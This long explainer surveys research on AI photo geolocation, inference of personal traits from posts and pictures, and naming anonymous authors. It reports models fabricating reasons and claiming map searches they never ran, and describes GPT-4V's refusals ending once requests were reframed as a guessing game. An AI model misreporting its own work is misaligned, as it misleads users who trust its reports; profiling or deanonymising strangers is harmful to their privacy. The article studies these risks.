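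A month later, the fact-checking team at 澎湃新闻, a Chinese news outlet known in English as The Paper, ran a smaller trial for *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026). They took ten photos from colleagues' phones, each taken in a different country, removed the coordinates, and gave the photos to six models and tools with the same prompt.

The free version of ChatGPT had a median error of 0.39 km, far below the 151 km of GeoGuessr's Champion Division. The open-source tool Geo-Sleuth followed with 0.63 km. By total GeoGuessr points, GeoSeer came first and ByteDance's chatbot Doubao second. The two rankings can differ because the median of ten errors depends only on the fifth and sixth smallest. ChatGPT placed six photos within 1 km, so its misses on the other four didn't affect its median but reduced its points. The fact-checkers warn that testing ten photos once may give a random result.

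Before the trial, the fact-checkers also rated how hard each photo would be for a person to locate. They expected a street scene beside the Hall of Justice in Los Angeles, with a clear bus stop sign, to be the easiest. It ranked only seventh of the ten photos by the models' combined points, mainly because Gemini placed it in Japan. All six tools located a photo from Spain within 1 km, although the fact-checkers had rated its difficulty 5 out of 10. These two cases suggest that people can misjudge which photos a model will be able to locate, though ten photos are too few to establish a pattern.

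Some of the tools' explanations were easier to check than others. For a seaside photo from Chile, ChatGPT identified a pier and cited a 2023 government decree that mentions the pier, promenade and boathouse at Bahía Porvenir. Gemini cited lens-shaped clouds, which form where strong, moist winds cross mountains. A reader can look up the decree and compare the shoreline, but the clouds fit many coasts. However, 澎湃新闻 notes that once a model has chosen the wrong place, further searches can easily add material that supports it.

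### Right answers with invented reasons

GeoRC tests the explanations themselves. Talreja and colleagues took 500 Street View scenes from popular GeoGuessr maps and had three expert players write down how they located each one. The players were Radu Casapu, the 2025 world champion, and Joshua Diao and Tejas Santanam, who play in the Champion Division. All three explained the same 150 scenes and divided the other 350 among themselves, for a total of 800 explanations.

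Georgia Tech summarises the result as 90% accuracy for the best model and 96% for the team. These figures are for naming the country, which is much easier than finding the street. The paper by Talreja and colleagues gives more exact figures for the experts: 97.3% for Casapu, 96.7% for Diao and 90.0% for Santanam. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 91.2%, slightly ahead of Santanam but behind the other two. The experts occasionally used the game's compass, which the models didn't have, to work out the hemisphere.

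A language model acting as judge compares each point in an explanation with everything the expert wrote about the scene and scores their similarity out of 100. The average of these scores is the explanation's precision. The judge then scores how well the explanation covers each of the expert's points, which gives the recall. F1 combines precision and recall.

| Explanations by | F1 | Right country |
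|---|---|---|
| Human experts, compared with each other | 56.7 | 90.0–97.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.7 | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4 | 91.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.2 | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.2 (11B) | 24.0 | 58.4% |
| A language model told the place but not shown the picture | 18.1 | – |

Even two experts agree only moderately, because a scene usually contains more than one good set of clues, so a realistic target is about 57 rather than 100. GPT-4.1 explained its answers best but was well behind the Gemini models at naming the country, so the two skills don't always go together. Llama's explanations were only slightly better than ones written without seeing the picture.

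The judge's scores differed from those of human graders by about 12 points on average, with a correlation of 0.69. This makes the score of any single explanation unreliable, though random errors mostly cancel out over 800 explanations. An expert's list of clues is also incomplete, so a model can lose points for a true and useful observation that the expert left out.

The individual errors are easier to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a white roadside post with an orange reflector as the German standard and chose Germany, but the road was in Czechia. In another scene, it correctly chose Ukraine. It reported blurry Cyrillic letters on a bus stop, interpreted them as part of a town's name, and then wrote that a Google Maps search had confirmed the exact village, although it had no access to Google Maps.

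Models also missed small details that the experts used. Yellow and black stripes on the end of a bridge pointed to Panama, and snow poles with long dashes at the edge of the road pointed to Norway. Talreja and colleagues suspect that reduced image resolution is partly to blame. Some of the experts' clues wouldn't help an investigator locate a stranger's phone photo. For example, players learn to recognise the Street View car and the quality of its camera in different countries.

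James Hays, who co-wrote GeoRC, thinks the models' explanations do not show how they reached their answers. In his view, a model recognises that a scene is in Italy for many reasons at once, then goes "hunting for evidence to support that". He asks why the features that models invent so often agree with the location they chose. The models also tend to state their conclusion first and then list the clues as justification, which fits his account.

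This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. A model that worked from a few clues might still invent others when asked for a full explanation. The editing experiments by Shi and colleagues also showed that small details affect the answer. Hays's account is consistent with this if the details contribute to recognition but the model can't report which ones mattered. Either way, an investigator can't treat the explanation as a record of how the model found the place, and has to check each clue against the picture.

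### Tests built for open-source work

Academic researchers have also built tests with investigators in mind. Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues tested nine models on private photos that had never been online. Most of the photos were from Europe and a few were from Mexico, and they showed towns, coasts and countryside, with and without landmarks. The paper, *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation*, was presented at an Italian cybersecurity conference in February 2026.

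Gemini 3 Pro did best, placing up to 66% of photos in the exact position and up to 95% in the right country. The correct answer for "exact position" could be either a city or a precise place, though, and Bellingcat would not accept a city as a finished geolocation.

The sample was also probably smaller than the 100 photos that Di Gisi and colleagues describe. Nearly all the percentages in their results match whole numbers of photos out of 41, and they say they removed many photos that contained sensitive personal details. If the scores are based on 41 photos, the 66% score represents 27 photos, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

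Di Gisi and colleagues compared four prompts. The first asked only for the location, and the second asked the model to write out its reasoning first. The third told the model to think step by step but output only the location, and the fourth had it alternate between observations and deductions. Written reasoning often lowered the scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the exact position for 49% of photos when it wrote out its reasoning and 63% when it gave only the answer. The researchers attribute the difference to mistakes the model makes while writing. This explanation is tentative because the gap is only about six of the 41 photos, and for most of the other models it was three or fewer.

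Plausible reasoning led Gemini 2.5 Pro to two wrong locations for an image of the harbour at Marzamemi in Sicily. With one prompt, it noted a flat-roofed building with arches, palm trees and warm evening light, and chose Tyre in Lebanon. With another, it mistook a red building on an islet for a Greek chapel and chose a beach in Crete. Palm trees and evening light occur all round the Mediterranean, so they couldn't support either choice.

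In other cases, Di Gisi and colleagues write that the model checked its clues against maps and Street View, but they don't describe giving it access to either. GeoRC reports that models claimed to have done map searches they could not have done, so these checks may also have been invented.

*OSINTbench*, by ccmdi, covers a wider range of work. Each case consists of one or more images, some background information and a set of tasks, which can involve finding a location, identifying a person, working out a time, or general analysis. This is closer to a real investigation, in which dating a photo may depend on first finding where it was taken. However, OSINTbench is a framework for running tests, and its public description contains no results. Users have to supply their own cases, and a second model judges most of the answers. ccmdi advises checking those judgements by hand.

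### Why the verdicts differ

Bellingcat has repeatedly warned investigators not to rely on models, while Anthropic describes its best models as close to superhuman. Their tests differ in almost every part of the design:

| | Bellingcat, June and August 2025 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of photos | 25, then 20 | 6,000 |
| Secrecy of the photos | Private, and dropped once published | Public Flickr photos, with a separate check on newer ones |
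| Baseline | Google Lens | GeoGuessr players, on different images |
| Tools | Those in each product, including search in Google AI Mode | None |
| Partial credit | A mark from 0 to 10 | Distance, and shares within fixed distances |
| Checkable reasons | Testers noted invented details but scored the place | Not scored |
| Effect of a confident error | A reason not to rely on the tool | One more miss, however large |

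The baseline alone can change how impressive the same model seems. In early 2025, reports described ChatGPT's ability to locate photos as "scary". The Map Room explains that Bellingcat's coverage differed largely because Bellingcat compared the models with reverse image search. An investigator who already has Google Lens gains little from a model that is only slightly better. For someone worried about privacy, it may matter more that a chatbot can now locate photos for anyone who asks. Anthropic's comparison with GeoGuessr players measures how far a model can replace scarce human skill.

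The choice of photos has a similar effect, as GPT-4.1's uneven results in the tests by Grainge and colleagues showed. Bellingcat's holiday photos include remote countryside, and Anthropic's Flickr set probably includes landmarks, so neither score can substitute for the other.

By October 2026 the two organisations' measurements had become surprisingly similar. Anthropic's best model placed 23.7% of photos within 1 km, and in Bellingcat's new round several models placed at least 10 of 52 (19%) within that distance. Bellingcat's top models also placed more than half of the photos within 25 km, so their median error was below 25 km, compared with 37 km for the best median in Anthropic's test. The models and photos were different, and 52 photos is a small sample, but worse results don't explain why Bellingcat's article is more sceptical.

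Testers disagree about whether a model is "near expert" or "not reliable" mostly because they need its answers for different purposes. Suppose a model places a quarter of photos within 1 km and half within 37 km. Its median error is comfortably lower than that of GeoGuessr's Champion Division, so "near expert" fairly describes how well it guesses from a single picture. But "not reliable" is also fair for an investigator who needs the right street, because the model would give a wrong answer at least three times out of four, often with a confident explanation.

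An unreliable model can still save a lot of work, because checking a place is usually much easier than finding it. If comparing a suggestion with satellite images takes five minutes and finding the place from scratch takes a day, a model that is right one time in four is well worth using. Higgins had this use in mind with the whisk. The danger is that people will skip the check, and neither kind of score measures how often they do.

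Neither test fully compares models with professional investigators. GeoRC tested expert players and models on the same scenes, and the world champion still led, but only at naming countries. A fairer test would give investigators and models the same unpublished photos, tools and time limit, and require both to give coordinates with supporting evidence.

Bellingcat's 0-to-10 scale reserves zero for a model that makes no attempt, so a confident wrong answer may score as well as an honest "I don't know", or better. Anthropic's median has a similar problem, because a bad guess counts the same whether it is 500 km away or on another continent. An investigator would want a score that deducts points for a confident wrong location.

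### How much of a 20-photo ranking could be luck

With 20 photos, even a large difference between two models may be due to chance. Suppose testers mark each answer right or wrong. Only the photos that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help to show which model is better. If there are six of these and the models are equally good, the probability that either one gets all six right is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. If there are five, the probability that either one gets all five right is about 6%.

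For a difference to be significant at the usual 5% level, one model must therefore locate at least six more photos than the other, a lead of 30 percentage points. The lead must be larger if each model locates some photos that the other misses. For example, if they differ on ten photos, one model must locate at least nine of them, because an 8–2 split is still compatible with chance.

Marks from 0 to 10 use more of the information in each answer. If the difference between two models' marks varies from photo to photo with a standard deviation of 4, the standard error of the average difference over 20 photos is 4/√20, or about 0.9. A gap of less than about 1.9 points could be due to chance. The true spread depends on the models and photos, so this is only a rough guide.

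Picking a winner from a long list makes the problem worse. If 24 models each had a 50% chance of getting each of 20 photos right, and their results were independent, the luckiest would typically get about 14 right and the unluckiest about 6. Real models tend to succeed on the same easy photos, which narrows the range, but luck would still partly determine which model came first.

So Google AI Mode's first place in August 2025 is weaker evidence than it looks, and its success at Noordwijk involved only one photo. GPT-5's decline is somewhat more convincing because Bellingcat saw it in more than one mode, but those modes are closely related and were tested on the same photos, so their results aren't independent.

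The 52 photos of the 2026 round allow only slightly finer comparisons. If two models each place about half of the photos within 25 km and their results are independent, a gap of up to about 19 percentage points, or ten photos, could still be chance. With Anthropic's 6,000 photos, the corresponding margin for the share within 1 km is about 1.5 points, which is small enough to distinguish Mythos Preview from Opus 5 but not from Mythos 5.

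## Deducing personal traits that nobody stated

Guesses about personal traits such as age, income and home town are harder to check than guesses about where a photo was taken, and easier to get right by luck. For example, a model that labels every nurse a woman will usually be correct without deducing anything about the individual nurse.

### Adding up weak clues

This forum comment is invented for illustration: "Late again because a tram was blocking the junction. Ate a cheese cob at my desk. Rent on the one-bed goes up to £800 next month, so it's cobs till payday."

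A cob is a bread roll in the East Midlands of England. Only a few British cities have trams in their streets, and £800 a month is too little for a one-bedroom flat in most of London. None of these clues is enough to identify a city, but together they suggest Nottingham. Bayes' rule gives the strength of the combination:

final odds = starting odds × LR(tram) × LR(cob) × LR(rent).

The likelihood ratio (LR) of a clue is the share of people in Nottingham who would write it, divided by the share of people elsewhere who would. Suppose 1% of the forum's users live in Nottingham, which makes the starting odds 1 to 99, and the three clues have ratios of 10, 15 and 2. The product of the ratios is 300, so the final odds are 300 to 99, or a probability of 75%. The strongest clue, "cob", would give only 13% on its own.

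Multiplying the ratios is valid only if people who mention one clue are no more likely to mention another, both among people in Nottingham and among people elsewhere. Suppose the writer also calls someone "duck", another East Midlands habit, which has a ratio of 15 on its own. Multiplying by 15 would raise the probability to 98%. But people who say "cob" mostly live where people also say "duck", so among them "duck" might be only 1.2 times as common in Nottingham as elsewhere. The correct probability would then be 78%.

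Dependence between clues can also make a clue stronger. People in Derby and Leicester say "cob" too, but neither city has trams, so the tram clue narrows the candidates by more than a factor of 10 after "cob" has already narrowed them. A clue may also point to a different trait from the one in question. "Cob" suggests where the writer grew up, but the writer may since have moved to Manchester, which has trams too.

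Overcounting of this kind is a known problem in systems that build user profiles. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) lists it as one possible reason why annotators reject a trait that a model has extracted from a conversation. Another is that the trait reflects a temporary task rather than the person.

### The Reddit experiment

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, ran the first comprehensive test of this ability in general-purpose language models. They sampled 520 public Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments in total, from forums likely to contain personal information. Two of the researchers read the profiles and labelled whatever they could work out about eight traits: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, current location, place of birth and income. They rated each label from 1 to 5 for how certain they were and how hard it was to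 work out.

The labellers could see which forum each comment came from, and for the harder labels they could use search engines, though not language models. The models saw only the comments and their dates. The prompt presented the task as a guessing game and asked for step-by-step reasoning and three guesses per trait.

The published examples are invented but closely resemble the real comments. In one, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 names Melbourne, where drivers make these turns. In another, someone from Ohio remembers watching the 1969 moon landing while in first grade. A first-grader is about six, so the writer was about 60 in 2023.

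GPT-4's first guess was correct for 85.5% of the labels that the researchers were at least "quite certain" about, and one of its three guesses was correct for 95.2%. There were only 1,066 such labels out of a possible 4,160 (520 profiles with eight traits each), so the scores cover about a quarter of the possible labels and don't mean that GPT-4 could fill in 85% of a random user's profile.

Human labelling took 112 hours, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes with eight parallel requests and cost about $20, making it roughly 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper. For someone who wants to profile thousands of strangers, that speed and low cost matter more than a few points of accuracy. A few correct traits can also narrow the search for a person's name.

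Reddit comments are common training material, so Staab and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised them. They gave models the beginnings of 720 long comments and asked for the rest. The models reproduced little except familiar jokes, web addresses and other widely copied text. Word-for-word recall is therefore unlikely to explain how well the models deduced personal traits, at least for the models they could test, which did not include Claude.

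Larger models did better. The smallest Llama 2 scored 51% and the largest scored 66%. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) finds the same general trend within model families but not between them. For example, Gemma 4 with 12 billion parameters did better than Qwen3 with 14 billion.

### Invented people and real photographs

Staab and colleagues could not publish the profiles without exposing the people in them. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues therefore built a substitute called SynthPAI, described in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (2024). They used GPT-4 to invent 300 profiles and had language-model agents play these people in simulated Reddit threads. The agents wrote 7,823 comments, which had to reflect their profiles without stating the traits. When 40 volunteers tried to tell these comments from real ones, they were right only 51.9% of the time.

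GPT-4 inferred 76% of the labelled traits in SynthPAI, about 10 points less than on the real profiles. Yukhymenko and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the fact that real people sometimes state their age or location. The 18 models they tested ranked in roughly the same order as on real data, so SynthPAI is useful for comparing models. It is less suitable for estimating the risk to a real user. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that SynthPAI's users post less often than real Reddit users and write much shorter posts. A model writing as a 60-year-old may also use clichés that another model expects from a 60-year-old, which would make the traits too easy to infer.

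Photographs reveal traits too, even when nobody is in them. For *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (2024), Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues collected pictures from Reddit, such as shots of rooms and kitchens, and labelled 554 traits of the people who had posted them. In one picture of a dormitory room, GPT-4V recognised the logo of the Green Bay Packers, an American football team, and inferred that the occupant lived in Wisconsin. That is a reasonable guess, but the team also has fans in other states.

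GPT-4V was right about 77.6% of the labels, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.1% to 81.1%. Only 9.7% of the labels came from pictures that showed any part of a person, and without those pictures it still scored 76.4%. GPT-4V took five minutes and cost $12, while the human labellers took 40 hours and cost $1,400.

GPT-4V's accuracy depended heavily on the prompt. When Tömekçe and colleagues asked for a trait directly, the model refused 54.5% of the time and got 20.6% of the labels right. Reframing the request as a game and adding reasoning instructions ended the refusals and raised its accuracy to 77.6%. Refusals explain only part of the gap, because even when GPT-4V answered the direct question, it was right less than half the time.

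The accuracy for each trait was:

| Trait | GPT-4, real comments | GPT-4, invented comments | GPT-4V, real photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% | 92.8% | 94.5% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% | 88.0% | – |
| Relationship status | 91.5% | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| Current location | 86.2% | 80.0% | 87.0% |
| Age | 78.3% | 69.4% | 74.4% |
| Occupation | 71.6% | 73.9% | 77.4% |
| Education | 67.8% | 73.0% | 77.8% |
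| Income | 62.5% | 66.7% | 46.3% |

The columns are only roughly comparable. For photos, a location counted as correct if the country was right, and GPT-4V matched the more precise part of the label only 58.4% of the time. Income was among the hardest traits in all three tests, and the figure for real comments is based on only 40 labels.

*The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) describes a system that compares many photos belonging to one person. The paper reports that this makes inferences more accurate, including those about abstract traits such as health and personality.

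### Evidence from style alone

In the Reddit examples, a reader can usually point to the phrase that reveals the trait. *Language Models Model Us* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 can also infer traits from essays in which no single phrase is decisive. The essays came from a dating site whose users had stated their own demographic details, so the correct answers didn't depend on a labeller's reading of the text.

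The researcher followed each essay with a question, such as whether the author was male or female, and recorded the probability the model gave to each option. GPT-3.5 was good at inferring gender, education and ethnicity. These essays were written for a dating site, where people describe themselves more than most writers do, so the researcher also tried student essays on set topics. The model still got gender right 80% of the time. Removing words that gave gender away lowered accuracy by only about 2 percentage points.

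These results may underestimate the model's ability to deduce personal traits. The researcher did not try to improve the prompt, and a commenter suggested that developers' efforts to reduce bias had made the model less willing to use what it had inferred. The researcher found this plausible, partly because GPT-4 scored no better than GPT-3.5.

### What remains after anonymisation

If models can use style and context, deleting names and places will not remove every clue. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments through a commercial anonymiser that removed the locations, ages, organisations and amounts of money it detected. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. For the easiest labels, where people had more or less stated the trait, accuracy across the traits tested fell from 85.0% to 43.9%. For the hardest, it fell only from 69.2% to 61.5%, but there were just 13 of these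 labels, so the difference is a single answer.

A document may also mention several people. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, April 2026) scores how well anonymisation protects each of them. Its benchmark, SPIA, contains 675 documents about 1,712 people. The documents are judgments from the European Court of Human Rights and invented online posts. For each person, annotators listed what a reader could infer in 15 categories, such as age, nationality and occupation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then tried to recover these facts from the anonymised documents.

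If O is the number of inferable facts about a person in the original and A is the number a model can still infer afterwards, the collective protection rate is

1 − (sum of A over all people) / (sum of O over all people).

The individual protection rate is the average of 1 − A/O across people, so each person counts equally. Suppose a judgment reveals eight facts about an applicant and two about a witness. After anonymisation, the model can still infer two facts about the applicant and both facts about the witness. Collective protection is 60%, but individual protection is 37.5%, the average of 75% for the applicant and 0% for the witness.

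One masking tool removed 99.7% of direct identifiers, such as names, from the court judgments, but the collective protection rate was only 33%. The best method tested reached 68%. A method designed to protect one chosen person from inference protected everyone else less well. One version protected 47% of the facts about the applicant but only 36% of the facts about all the people in a judgment.

Some of the remaining 67% didn't take clever deduction, because sex is one of the categories and masking tools generally leave "he" and "she" in place. The score also isn't adjusted for lucky guesses. Even so, the gap between 99.7% and 33% is strong evidence that counting deleted names is a poor measure of privacy.

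Some defences change the model's response instead of removing the clues. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines careful rewriting of a post with a short string of text at the end that makes a model refuse to guess. The accuracy of open models' guesses fell from about 50% to under 5%. Much of that fall comes from refusals, so another model or a human may still be able to use any clues that the rewriting left in.

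### Deduction or a lucky stereotype

Accuracy alone can't separate a sound deduction from a stereotype that happens to be right. Suppose a test contains posts by 90 female and 10 male nurses. A model that always answers "woman" scores 90%. A model that uses what each nurse wrote, and is right about 80% of the women and 80% of the men, scores 80%. Calculating accuracy separately for women and men, then averaging the two, reverses the order, because the first model then scores 50% and the second still scores 80%.

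Staab and colleagues give an example of a sound deduction about sex. A Swiss writer mentions having to complete "obligatory RS" before university. RS is the army's recruit school, which is compulsory only for men, so the writer is almost certainly male. If the writer had mentioned studying engineering instead, "male" might still be the more likely answer, but a model should give it much less confidence.

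The simplest check is to compare a model with someone who always gives the most common answer. GPT-4 identified the author's gender 90.2% of the time in a set of 1,900 Twitter users, drawn from a collection with equal numbers of men and women. Always giving the same answer would score about 50%, so the model must have used something in the tweets. Staab and colleagues also simulated chatbots that steer a conversation to extract personal details, and these identified the user's sex 67.9% of the time. That is much less impressive if half of the simulated users were women.

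Models have learned the base rates. Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 census records with one trait missing, such as income or sex, and it did noticeably better than always choosing the most common answer. The records contained no writing, only facts such as occupation, age and district. This knowledge helps a model weigh real clues, but it is also the source of the stereotypes.

A more direct test is to remove the clues and see whether accuracy falls. If it doesn't, the model was probably not using them. In *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested several anonymisers on Reddit-style questions and answers. Their own method cut the model's accuracy on location from 59.3% to 9.8% but barely changed its accuracy on income, which went from 73.6% to 74.5%. The model evidently needed clues to name a city, whereas it may have guessed income by choosing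 the most common bracket. On SynthPAI, however, the same method reduced accuracy on income from 74.5% to 60.5%, so the model does sometimes use clues to guess income.

Testers can also choose people who don't fit the stereotype. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) does this for age, using texts that run against expectations, by writers whose ages were on record. Six leading models misjudged writers' ages and were badly calibrated, and explaining their answers did not correct the mistakes. As a case study, it shows that the error occurs in current models but not how common it is.

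*The Personalization Mirage* (2026) measures how often 12 models drew unsupported conclusions about invented users. The rate was 44.8% for users who fit common stereotypes and 37.0% for users who defied them, and every model had a higher rate for the first group. This is probably because a model can apply fewer stereotypes to an unusual profile. But in both groups, most of the unsupported conclusions were plain fabrications, so avoiding stereotypes would not make a model's profiles reliable.

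Calibration checks show whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, including when its evidence is weak. If 90% of nurses in a test are women, a model that gives every nurse a 90% chance of being a woman is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.09, where lower is better. If another model finds conclusive clues for half of the nurses and gives the same 90% for the rest, its score is 0.045. So good calibration alone doesn't prove deduction, and the model must also score better than one that uses only the base rate. A model that gives every nurse a 99% chance scores 0.098, only slightly worse than the model that always gives 90%, but the calibration check still exposes its overconfidence because only 90% of its answers are right.

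A model can express doubt only if the test allows it. *GraphProfiler* (2026) lets the model answer "Unknown", tells it not to guess from stereotypes, and asks for a confidence rating and the clues behind each answer. *InferPriv* (2026), which tests what an outsider could infer from messages an AI assistant sends on its user's behalf, allows up to three guesses and tells the model to leave unused places blank. Staab and colleagues asked for three guesses every time, so their test did not measure how well GPT-4 could tell a strong clue from a weak one.

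Asking a model to explain its guess helps less than one might hope. *DAIQ* (2025) found that models guess a person's gender or race from a question that contains no such information, then justify the guess with stereotypes. Developers call this "ungrounded inference" in their system cards. Repeated runs gave similar results, which suggests that the guesses come from the models' fixed assumptions rather than chance.

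### How far to trust the human labels

Most of these scores measure agreement with a human reader. Two of the labellers in the Reddit experiment independently labelled about a quarter of the data and agreed on 222 of 246 traits, or 90%. GPT-4 matched 92.7% of the labels they agreed on, compared with 85.5% overall. Some of its apparent errors may therefore have come from doubtful labels, though the traits they agreed on were probably also easier to deduce.

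Agreement between two people doesn't prove that they are right, since both may rely on the same stereotype. SynthPAI allows a better check because its profiles are known in advance, and the human labels matched them only 83% of the time. Yukhymenko and colleagues discarded the labels that didn't match, but nobody can do this for real Reddit users whose traits are unknown.

The problem is most serious for the photographs. Tömekçe and colleagues labelled each picture by eye, then read the poster's last 100 comments and dropped labels that the comments contradicted. If a labeller decided that a tidy bedroom belonged to a woman and the comments didn't indicate the poster's sex, the label could stay. A model with the same bias would then get credit for a deduction. Gemini-Pro often replied that it couldn't infer anyone's sex from a picture without a person in it. The researchers counted this reply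 as wrong, although for some pictures it may have been the best answer.

Human labels also limit what a test can measure. If a model notices a regional phrase that the labeller missed, no label will match its inference, so the test can't reveal an ability that exceeds the labeller's. People are also not good at spotting the risk that a model will infer personal traits from a text. In *Beyond PII*, Wang and Feamster (2026) asked 240 Americans to judge what a model could infer from short texts, and the participants did only a little better than chance.

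Traits recorded separately from the text, such as the dating site's answers or the seventeen-year-old's age, avoid this limit. However, people lie about their age, and many texts contain no evidence of the trait, so a low score may be the best anyone could achieve. A score clearly above the base rate still means the text contained usable evidence, even if no human reader can find it.

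## Naming the author of an unsigned text

Stylometry is the study of measurable habits of writing, and people have long used it to settle disputes about authorship. In 1964 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace counted common words to work out whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison wrote twelve disputed *Federalist* essays, and concluded that it was Madison. Words such as "the", "of" and "upon" are useful because a writer tends to use them at a similar rate whatever the subject.

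A standard measure is Burrows' Delta, which John Burrows published in 2002. For each of n common words, the analyst works out how many standard deviations a text's rate lies above or below the average for the whole collection. If zᵢ is that number for word i, the distance between texts A and B is

Delta(A, B) = (1/n) · Σ |zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)|.

Suppose an unsigned letter scores 1.5 for "upon" and −0.5 for "while". Smith's known letters score 1.0 and 0, so their average distance from the unsigned letter is 0.5. Jones's letters score −1.0 and 0.5, so their average distance is 1.75, and the analyst chooses Smith. Real analyses use a hundred or more words.

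Comparing counts of stylistic features requires a closed list of candidates and plenty of signed writing from each. If the real author isn't on the list, the method still picks the nearest candidate. Some newer systems combine these counts with a language model's reasoning, as Zhang and Zhang (2026) do for news articles in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*.

A user can ask a general model who wrote a text without supplying a list of candidates or samples of their writing. The model has to produce the name from what it learned in training, and it could in principle name any of millions of people. *Automated Deanonymization is Here* (Jeff Kaufman, 2026) describes how much easier this made identifying writers. In 2023, Kaufman identified users of a discussion forum by writing his own stylometry code and running it on the exported posts of a small group. By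 April 2026, he could tell a chatbot that he had a fun puzzle and ask who wrote the text.

### Piper's test

The journalist Kelsey Piper keeps a set of private tests for new models. In one, she gives a model about 1,000 words that she wrote but never published and asks who wrote them. On 17 April 2026 she announced that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had passed. She wrote that earlier models had generally given "flattering wrong answers" (post reproduced in SFist, 2026).

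Piper then tried shorter texts and other genres. The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* gives her account of the results:

| Piper's unpublished text | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a column on a Ukrainian TV series (125 words) | Piper | Matthew Yglesias | Scott Alexander |
| School progress report | Piper | Freddie deBoer | Duncan Sabien |
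| Film review | Piper | Piper | Ursula Vernon |
| Fantasy novel (about 500 words) | Piper | K.J. Parker | – |
| College application essay from 15 years earlier | Piper | Piper | – |

Piper had turned off the chatbot's memory and used incognito mode. A friend got the same result on his own computer, and she got it through the API, the interface programmers use to send text directly to a model. For the film review, she also told the model not to search the web.

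The extra checks were useful because Claude's incognito mode still gives the model a user's custom instructions. Claude at first gave one of Piper's readers other names, and the reader noticed that most of them came from a list of favourite writers in the reader's settings. After the reader deleted the list, Claude repeatedly named Piper.

Some of the texts contained clues to who wrote them. The 125 words were recognisably the start of a political column, and the application essay described policy debating, which Piper had written about publicly. The identifications from the film review and the progress report are harder to explain this way, although she had written about education.

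Claude could not name Piper's friends who had published little under their own names. Given one friend's messages from a private Discord channel, it named two other members of the channel, including Piper. Piper concludes that people pick up writing habits from their social circle.

In *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, Mills draws a more sceptical conclusion from the same result. If Claude answers "Kelsey Piper" for anyone who writes like her circle, it may be matching texts to the best-known writer in a niche, which would make its correct answers about Piper herself less impressive. Testing this would require counting how often the model gives her name for other people's writing, which Piper does not report.

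### Replications and failures

Other well-known writers soon reported similar results. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, whom Opus 4.7 identified from unpublished fiction. The model needed 1,441 words of a romance novel she had begun almost 20 years earlier and 1,132 words of a more recent science fiction novel. It needed only 124 words from parts of her eulogy for her mother.

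Kaufman gave Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini two paragraphs from unpublished blog posts and one from an email about the fans in a dance hall. All three named him each time, so the ability was not confined to Opus 4.7. None of them identified him from four drafts of his 2003 college application essays. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that Claude also identified its writer Tom Chivers, but he used a passage from his 2019 book, which Claude may have memorised in training.

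Less famous people had mixed results. Stevens, in *Claude knows who you are*, calls himself one of the most minor internet personalities, yet Opus 4.7 named him from two new paragraphs about a jiu-jitsu move. He had hardly ever written about the sport. His success rate was about 90% on one day and about 15% on the next, and some people who tried his exact prompt got other names. (With the next model, Opus 4.8, it was zero, as he reports in *Claude doesn't know who you are*.)

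Mills has blogged under his own name for over ten years, but Claude could not identify him even from a published post that revealed his blog's title. Claude identified another tester in four of eight attempts. It seemed to succeed by associating the content with the tester's public profile, and the texts it failed on were in the tester's usual style. If Claude mainly recognised style, one would expect the opposite.

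In *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, Järviniemi, a Finnish AI researcher, repeated each test several times and counted the answers. In one test, he told the model that he was testing whether models could identify him, and included two short messages, one of which mentioned a list of about 20 Finns. In 30 runs, Opus 4.7 gave his name 12 times and his surname with the wrong first name once. The other 17 times it named Kaj Sotala, another Finn who writes on the same forum as Järviniemi. The model could have narrowed the answer to these two men from the content alone, because few well-known Finns run such experiments.

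Järviniemi's 500-word English essay on the philosophy of science is better evidence that Claude uses more than content to identify an author. He removed sentences from the end until Claude stopped naming him. Removing one sentence, about being anxious that other people would dismiss an idea, reduced the correct answers from 6 out of 12 to none. He thinks this suggests that the model uses style. The older Opus 4.6 named him in three of six runs on the Finnish messages, about as often as Opus 4.7, but never from this essay. So Opus 4.7's advantage appeared in the text with fewer explicit clues.

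He also gave Opus 4.7 a single bland sentence about a discussion with the writer's mother, to see how it answers with almost no evidence. When it named anyone, it most often named the blogger Scott Alexander. This supports Mills's suspicion that the model tends to guess famous writers from one part of the internet.

These testers were all self-selected, and people who get a startling result are more likely to publish it. The reports therefore show that the ability exists but not how common it is. To measure that, researchers would need to test many texts by many writers, chosen before anyone knows which ones the model will recognise.

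### Eighteen thousand texts

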